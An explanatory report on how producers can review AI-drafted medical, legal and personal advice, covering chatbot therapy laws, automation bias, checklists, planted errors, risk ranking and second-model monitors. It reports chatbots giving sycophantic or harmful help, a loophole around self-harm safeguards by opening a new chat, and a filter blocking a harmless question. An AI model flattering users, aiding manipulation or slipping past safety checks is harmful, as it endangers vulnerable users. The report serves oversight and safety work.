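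By November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also counted Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Some of these laws are narrower than "ban" suggests. Tennessee's prohibits AI systems that advertise or represent themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026). California's governor vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI psychotherapy, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

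Leaving ordinary advice outside these laws is sensible, because a state can't license every conversation about a marriage. But whether the laws cover a product depends more on how it is presented than on what effects its advice could have.

### What stands in for a reviewer

Without a person to check each reply, companies rely on training, software meant to detect danger, and users' own efforts to get a fairer answer. Training against sycophancy can improve millions of conversations at once, but it doesn't help someone who still gets a bad reply.

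Crisis classifiers scan messages during the conversation. If the messages suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, the software shows the user a banner with helplines. Anthropic also wants Claude to direct people at risk to helplines, professionals, or friends they trust. Moen counts twelve laws in eleven states that require companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, to refer users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York will go further from January 2027 by forbidding a dozen kinds of "unsafe" chatbot behaviour with users under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

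Showing a helpline number takes almost no effort and could save a life, so a few false alarms are acceptable. But the protection is narrow. Common Sense Media (2026) found that testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat with Claude could open a new one and get detailed information about harmful substances. A classifier for self-harm will also miss someone who is in danger from another person.

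Tan and colleagues tested software designed to target manipulation. Llama 3.2 had given harmful help with 69% of the manipulative requests, and a general safety instruction lowered this only to 60%. The researchers then used a second model to score each reply and replaced the harmful ones with a refusal. The second model detected no harmful help in the filtered replies. This test was partly circular because the same model was used for filtering and grading, but GPT-5.4 also detected none. The filter's input had included which requests were manipulative. When the researchers withheld that information, the second model still detected no harmful help after filtering, but the filter also blocked a good answer to a user who asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that nobody else understood her.

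Users can also ask the chatbot for the other person's view. The man could ask how his sister would describe the wedding, or what a friend of hers would say about his excuse. This is worth trying because agreeable replies tend to leave that perspective out, though Cheng and colleagues did not test whether asking for it changes anyone's mind. The chatbot would also have to invent her side from his account, so it might portray her as hurt but reasonable and leave out the speech he promised. Asking someone who knows them both would be better. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned seeking other support, from friends and family to professionals and websites.

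### A partner who checks her phone

Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend reads her messages, keeps her bank card and gets angry when she visits her sister. Last night she came home late and he didn't speak to her. She asks whether she is being selfish and how to make it up to him.

A sycophantic reply here could agree that he is a monster or agree with her that she is selfish. Advice to consider the other person's side would have helped the man who missed the wedding, but in this case it could also do harm.

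| Reply | If he is controlling her | If her account leaves out something important |
|---|---|---|
| "He is abusive. Leave tonight." | She may leave without a safe plan, and he may react violently | She may end a relationship that the couple could have repaired |
| "He sounds worried. Talk it over and compromise." | She may give up seeing her sister and blame herself | The couple may sort it out |
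| "These are warning signs. Are you afraid of him?" | She may recognise the danger and get help | She answers some unnecessary questions |

There may be an innocent explanation, such as that she has a gambling problem and asked him to keep the card. A reviewer can't tell from the message, but the third reply doesn't depend on knowing, and its worst outcome is far milder than those of the other two. It can say that isolation from family and control of money are warning signs, whatever his reasons, and ask whether he has threatened or hurt her. It can also give her the number of a domestic abuse helpline and advise her not to confront him before speaking to someone there.

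A reviewer trained to recognize domestic abuse could improve an AI's draft advice to a woman about her boyfriend, even though the reviewer can't decide which of them is right. The reviewer could quickly see that the draft never asks about safety, or that it tells the woman to show her boyfriend the conversation. Two such reviewers would probably agree on those points more readily than on whether the couple should separate.

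The boyfriend might tell the same chatbot that his girlfriend comes home late and hides things from him, and ask how to get her to share her location. A reviewer who saw only that message might take him for a worried man whose partner is lying to him, and approve a friendly script for persuading her. The chatbot would then be helping him watch the woman it had just tried to protect.

Review also takes time, which can be dangerous for a woman whose partner reads her phone. If a company holds its reply for an hour so that a specialist can check it, the notification may arrive while he is holding the phone. The company could show her a helpline number immediately and ask how and when it can safely reach her before it sends anything more.

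## Review processes that producers can sustain

In most of the reviews described so far, an AI system writes a complete draft, and a person reads it and decides whether to send it. Producers like this arrangement because it is easy to set up. But it is a poor way to find errors, because the reviewer sees a plausible answer before thinking about the question.

### Why reading a finished draft fails

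Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, affects specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

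Errors from language models mislead physicians as well. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free suggestions. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and only about 70% consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Training and the freedom to ignore the AI evidently did not prevent the errors from lowering scores.

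Part of the problem is anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first answer one sees, whatever its source. Gaube and colleagues tested this by taking medical advice written by people and labelling some of it as AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made accuracy significantly worse whatever the label. Reminding reviewers that a draft came from an AI may therefore do little to protect them from anchoring.

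The effect is probably smaller in ordinary work than in the mammogram experiment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a pooled analysis in which wrong advice from older decision software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers could not tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had helped prepare the consultation. But those doctors also saw their patients, whereas a clinician who checks a drafted message usually has only the message and the record.

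Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew what share to expect. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Tiredness may contribute, but the main cause seems to be that people who rarely see a problem become readier to answer "nothing wrong". At the 10% rate, a majority vote of seven students missed even more cancerous cells than the average student did, because the students tended to err in the same direction.

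*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a search for cues, but an omission gives reviewers no cue. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how confident people can be in that situation. In the study, 36 people wrote short programs with an AI agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the visible tests but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks. In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who found the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it.

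### Judging the case first

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the draft. When a patient asks whether she can stop her antidepressant, the clinician would read the message and the record and write a short note, such as "lower in steps, warn about withdrawal, ask about mood", before the software shows the draft. This should also help the clinician catch omissions, such as a missing warning about withdrawal, by comparing the draft with the note.

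*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which asking people to decide before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance on it. Results were less encouraging in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which 70 US physicians worked through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

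That result leaves open whether judging first improves review. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy. Judging first should matter most when the draft is wrong, and the trial was not designed to test that case.

Physicians who judged first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds longer among those who followed the instructions. That is a small increase for a case that takes ten minutes or more, but it would be a large one for a patient's message, on which the physicians at UC San Diego spent only about a minute and a half. A clinic could reasonably reserve this method for messages where an error could do serious harm.

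### Checklists and sources

A checklist is a cheaper way to look for omissions when many messages resemble one another. It should list what must be present, because a reviewer will usually notice a strange sentence without being told to look for one. For a reply about stopping an antidepressant, it might have four items:

- the current dose and how long the patient has taken it, checked against the record
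- the steps for lowering the dose and the length of each
- the withdrawal symptoms to expect
- the symptoms that need urgent help, and whom to call

A clinic can draw some items for its review checklist from its own corrections to AI drafts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages in 200 AI-drafted notes at a Californian medical centre. Of these passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Style edits were much less common. But a log of corrections leaves out the errors that staff habitually miss, so the clinic should also add items from guidelines and complaints.

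No trial seems to have tested checklists for AI-drafted advice. The closest evidence comes from Ki and colleagues, who gave a table of questions to people judging Spanish translations. The table led to more correct decisions than back-translation alone. A four-item checklist might take a minute, mostly to open the record. A twenty-item checklist would take much longer, and a busy reviewer would probably start ticking items without checking them.

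Checking claims against a source works well when the source is close at hand. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on software that turns speech into clinical notes. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of these notes can compare them with what people said. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note, far more than they usually give a message. The paper also reports that most errors in AI-generated notes were omissions.

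People check less when checking takes more effort. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra effort. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they can reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Producers should therefore show the relevant line of the guideline next to the dose in the draft. A bare link to a 90-page document makes the draft look well supported but discourages the reviewer from checking it.

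### Planting known errors

After adopting these remedies, a producer can measure how many errors its reviewers still miss by planting faulty drafts in the queue and counting how many they catch, as Utah could in its trial. Counting edits isn't enough, because physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues edited faulty drafts and still missed the error.

Estimating reviewers' detection rate reliably takes more planted errors than a small producer might expect. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, their measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%. The planted errors should also include omissions and advice that doesn't fit the recipient, because testing only with misspelt drug names would overstate the detection rate.

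Planted cases can also change how people review. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a website for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got immediate feedback on those. In one version, 20% of these test images showed cancerous cells, the same share as in the rest, and participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. In another version, where 50% of the test images showed cancerous cells, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the rest but raised more false alarms. In a clinic, a false alarm could mean that a physician deletes good advice, so the producer should watch for false alarms too.

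The alertness that follows an obvious failure may not last. In the programming study, participants fixed half of the hidden faults that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one planted error a month would do little to keep a reviewer alert. Feedback on real work may help more. Participants saw their results halfway through and fixed 51% of hidden faults in the second half, up from 28% in the first, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

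Reviewing two planted drafts in a queue of 200 takes about 1% of the reviewers' time, and someone also has to write them. The producer also needs a reliable way to stop planted drafts from going out, or the test could harm a patient.

### Choosing what to review

When a producer cannot review everything, the simplest way to choose what to review is by fixed rules, such as having a clinician read every message that changes a dose. A rule is easy to explain and audit, and it does not depend on anyone's estimate of risk. But the dose rule needs software that recognises a dose change however the AI words it, including "Take it every other day from now on", which does not contain the word "dose". Rules also miss the kinds of dangerous message that nobody thought to list.

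Risk ranking can find some of those. The producer scores each output for signs of trouble and reviews the highest-scoring ones first. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested this on English translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Few people can check such translations, so it matters which ones they read.

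Three AI models each translated 15,493 passages. Metzger first ranked the 46,479 translations by risk, using three signals: how unusual the Pali wording was, how much a translation differed from the other two, and how far its meaning seemed to be from the original's, according to software that compares texts numerically. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would capture an estimated 40.0% of the major errors, and reviewing the riskiest 40% would capture 63.2%. The second fifth of the list held 23% of the errors, barely more than the 20% expected in a random fifth. The fifth that looked safest still held about 12%.

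Metzger then tried other combinations. With a score based mostly on unusual wording, and partly on disagreement between the translations, the riskiest 20% contained 60.6% of the major errors. The figure averaged 54.9% when Metzger chose the weights on some passages and tested them on others, which is a fairer estimate of how the score would perform on new texts.

These percentages depend on labels from AI models. Three models judged a sample of 3,000 translations with the help of a published human translation, and the majority verdict became the label. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, separately labelled 500 of them. Of the 117 that the AI panel had labelled major errors, Metzger agreed on 85, called 26 minor and found six acceptable. The panel had caught 93% of the errors that Metzger considered major. Judged by this one person's labels, the panel overstated the severity of errors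 more often than it missed major ones.

Advice may be harder to rank for review than scripture translations. Unusual wording is a good sign of difficulty in a translation, but a common question about a painkiller can be dangerous if the patient also takes a blood thinner. A system's accuracy also doesn't show how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. Producers should test a ranking on errors from their own outputs before relying on it.

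### What a day's review achieves

Suppose a company sends 1,000 outputs a day and has time to review 200. Its reviewers catch 70% of the serious errors they see. The share of all serious errors that they correct is:

share of serious errors in the reviewed outputs × detection rate

If the company chooses the 200 at random, they will contain about 20% of the serious errors, so the reviewers will correct 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% of all serious errors. If it chooses them using a ranking as good as Metzger's first one, they will contain 40%, and the reviewers will correct 0.40 × 0.70 = 28%. The table assumes 30 serious errors a day, about the rate Metzger estimated for the Pali translations.

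| How the company chooses the 200 | Serious errors among them | Corrected | Sent to recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 4.2 (14%) | 25.8 |
| Metzger's first ranking | 12 | 8.4 (28%) | 21.6 |
| Metzger's improved ranking | 18.2 | 12.7 (42%) | 17.3 |

Ranking doubles or triples the number of serious errors that reviewers catch, but more than half still go out in every row. Ranking may also make reviewers slightly better at spotting errors, because about one in 17 of the outputs they review would contain an error with the first ranking, compared with one in 33 with random choice.

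Careful reading matters as much as good ranking. If reviewers using the first ranking caught only a third of the errors in what they read, as the physicians did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, they would correct about 13% of all errors. That is slightly worse than careful reviewers would do if they chose what to read at random.

A manager might want the reviewers to read twice as fast and cover 400 outputs. With the first ranking, those 400 would contain 63.2% of the serious errors. The reviewers would have to catch at least 44% of them to match the original 28%. They might not manage that, since in the programming study the people who found the fault had spent nearly twice as long.

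### What random samples can show

Random review corrects few errors, but it is the only one of these methods that gives a fair estimate of how many errors there are. A ranked sample overrepresents risky outputs by design, and complaints include only the errors that recipients noticed.

As with Utah's first 250 patients, a clean record sets only an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose reviewers check 300 random outputs and find no serious errors. If 1% of all outputs had serious errors, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the company can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. At 1,000 outputs a day, about ten people could still be getting seriously wrong advice every day.

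If the reviewers catch only 70% of serious errors and find none in a sample of 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, or 14 people a day. Even with perfect reviewers, a company would need about 3,000 checks with no serious errors to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and those checks would take all of the reviewers' time for 15 days. It would also have to start again whenever it switched models, because the old sample came from a different system.

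Random samples are still worthwhile because, together with planted errors, they let a company measure the chance of an error and the detection rate used in the cost test. Otherwise, the company would have to guess these values.

### A second AI model as first reader

A second AI model can read every output and send the suspicious ones to a person. Metzger tested this by having three strong models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score translations from 0 to 100 without seeing a human version. In the sample of 3,000, the 10% with the worst scores contained 81.6% of the major errors. That figure is partly circular because the same three models also supplied the labels. By Metzger's own labels for the 500 translations, the 20% with the worst scores contained 73.6% of the major errors. Both samples had unusually many errors, so neither figure applies directly to the example of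 1,000 outputs.

A weaker first reader found fewer of the errors. When models of about the same class as the translators did the scoring, the 20% they scored worst contained only 56.0% of the errors in Metzger's labels. A producer that already writes its drafts with the strongest model available has no stronger one to check them.

Two similar models may also share errors. If both were trained on the same outdated guideline, the second will approve the first one's outdated dose. If neither model's input mentions that the patient is pregnant, neither will flag a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. If two readers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both. If they miss the same errors, the figure stays at 30%.

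The Pali results fall between these extremes. When each panel of models flagged the 10% it rated riskiest, the strong panel missed 38 of the 207 major errors in the sample and the weaker panel missed 80. If their misses had been unrelated, both panels would have missed about 15 of the same errors. They both missed 33, even though they shared no models and used models from different companies. Some errors are probably hard for any reader, so using a model from another developer is sensible but doesn't guarantee that it will catch what the first one missed.

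The first reader also affects the person who reads next. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to make that influence helpful. In the trial, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the signals.

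Half of the cases in that trial were faulty, far more than a working clinic would see. After 100 green lights in a row, a physician may stop reading when the light is green. Older software for marking suspicious areas on scans had a similar effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had found without help. A producer should therefore let the first reader add outputs to the review queue but never remove one that a fixed rule has put there.

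The first reader should also work without seeing a person's opinion, because an AI that has read a physician's opinion is a poor check on that physician. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but judging by the transcripts, it did not always do so.

### A person working alone without expertise

A self-employed fitness coach uses a chatbot to answer about five questions a day from clients. He has time to read every answer, so he doesn't need a ranking or a sample, but he can't judge most of the medical content. Non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Practice with AI is unlikely to make up for the missing knowledge. In the programming study, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners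 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

The coach should review the parts he can judge. He knows whether the answer has the client's age, injuries and goals right, and he can look up each number in a source he trusts. If the answer goes beyond general information and tells the client what to do about a drug, a symptom, a debt or a legal problem, a qualified person must review it. The coach probably has no physician on call, so he should send the client to a doctor or pharmacist with the question. It is also worth taking a minute to check the answer with a second AI model. He should hold the answer if the model flags a problem, but he shouldn't treat a clean result as a reason to send it.

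For his records, he needs only one spreadsheet line per answer, listing the question, the AI's answer, what he sent, the source he checked and the name of anyone qualified who read it. If he later learns that the chatbot has been giving a wrong figure for safe weight loss, he can find the clients who received it.

He should not pass on an answer that tells a client to start, stop or change a drug, or that a symptom is harmless, unless a qualified person has approved it. The same applies to a number he can't trace to a source and to safety instructions translated into a language he can't read, though a translated greeting is fine. If a client asks about a quarrel at home, he can talk as a friend would. If she seems afraid of her partner, he should ask how he can safely give her a helpline number and should not pass on the chatbot's plan.

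### A small clinic or advice firm

Suppose a clinic with three clinicians gets 60 AI-drafted replies a day, and 20 of them concern drugs, symptoms or test results.

A clinician, preferably one who knows the patient, reviews all 20 medical replies before use, always with the record open. She judges the case first and then uses a short checklist. If this adds two minutes to each reply, the clinic has to fit 40 more minutes a day into someone's schedule. If it adds the work to the end of the day instead, the clinicians will probably read faster. A trained receptionist can check names and dates in the other 40 replies and pass on anything that turns out to be medical.

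Some AI drafts need more careful checking than others. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write notes from consultations. The doctors reported more errors when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) and when the patient's first language was not English (31%). The researchers suggest extra checking in such cases and sometimes not using the tool. A clinic could do the same with messages, for example by letting a clinician write to a patient with six diagnoses without an AI draft.

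In an advice firm, the fixed rule should cover every personal recommendation. The reviewer should be an adviser who has asked the client about her debts and when she will need the money. US brokerage firms must also get a principal's approval where FINRA requires it. Reports for clients need a different check. *Use and outputs*, from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), gives the example of a small consultancy that puts an AI-written statistic in a client's report after only a light review. The client looks for the cited study and finds that it does not exist. The firm then has someone who knows the subject review every AI output, and it checks each citation against the original. This takes time, but much less than redoing the report.

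The clinic or firm should keep the draft, the final message, and the reviewer's name, changes and reasons. Two planted errors a week would give it only 20 in ten weeks, too few to measure the detection rate precisely. The errors are more useful as practice, if the staff discuss the ones they missed together soon afterwards.

A clinician should hold an AI draft if she cannot open the patient's record or if a colleague disagrees with her on a point that could do serious harm. If the patient describes something urgent, she should phone the patient. If messages are still waiting at the end of the day, the clinic can send a short reply that a clinician wrote in advance, saying when to expect an answer and where to get help sooner. It should not send an AI draft that nobody has had time to read.

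### A company with thousands of outputs a day

Suppose a health company sends 5,000 outputs a day and its reviewers have time for 1,000. It could divide their time as follows.

| Outputs | Reviews a day | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All those that a fixed rule selects, such as dose changes | 600 | To have a qualified person see every one |
| The riskiest of the rest | 330 | To find dangerous outputs that the rules miss |
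| A random sample of the rest | 50 | To estimate how many errors remain |
| Planted errors | 20 | To measure the detection rate |

Qualified reviewers check the outputs in their own fields, and the company should not pay them by the number they approve. Drafts from every row should look the same in the queue, or reviewers will read the random ones less carefully. A model from a different developer can do the ranking. Other staff should plant the errors and analyse the results, because a manager whose bonus depends on fast replies has a reason to plant easy ones. At this pace, the company has 300 random checks after six days and 100 planted errors after five.

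A translation company can use the same plan with different rules. It can send out most menus without review but have a translator check every line about allergens, and it can order full post-editing for drug leaflets.

For each output, the company needs to record the model version, the risk score, any rule that applied, the reviewer, the time spent and the changes made. It should calculate detection rates separately for false statements and omissions, since a good overall rate can hide a poor one for omissions. It also needs a way to contact recipients when a random check finds an error in a message already sent.

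On some days the fixed rule will select 1,200 outputs when the reviewers can read only 1,000. The company should then hold the extra 200 or replace them with general information and a way to reach a clinician, but warnings to seek emergency care should go out at once. If the rule selects too many outputs every week, the company should add reviewers or stop offering that kind of advice.

A company should sometimes hold a whole category of replies. If a random check finds a reply that tells a patient to double a missed dose, the company should hold all replies about missed doses until it knows the cause. It should also hold a category if the share of planted errors that reviewers catch falls below a limit it set in advance. When it changes the model, it should temporarily go back to reviewing every recommendation in the riskiest categories, as Utah required in the first phase of its prescription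 trial.
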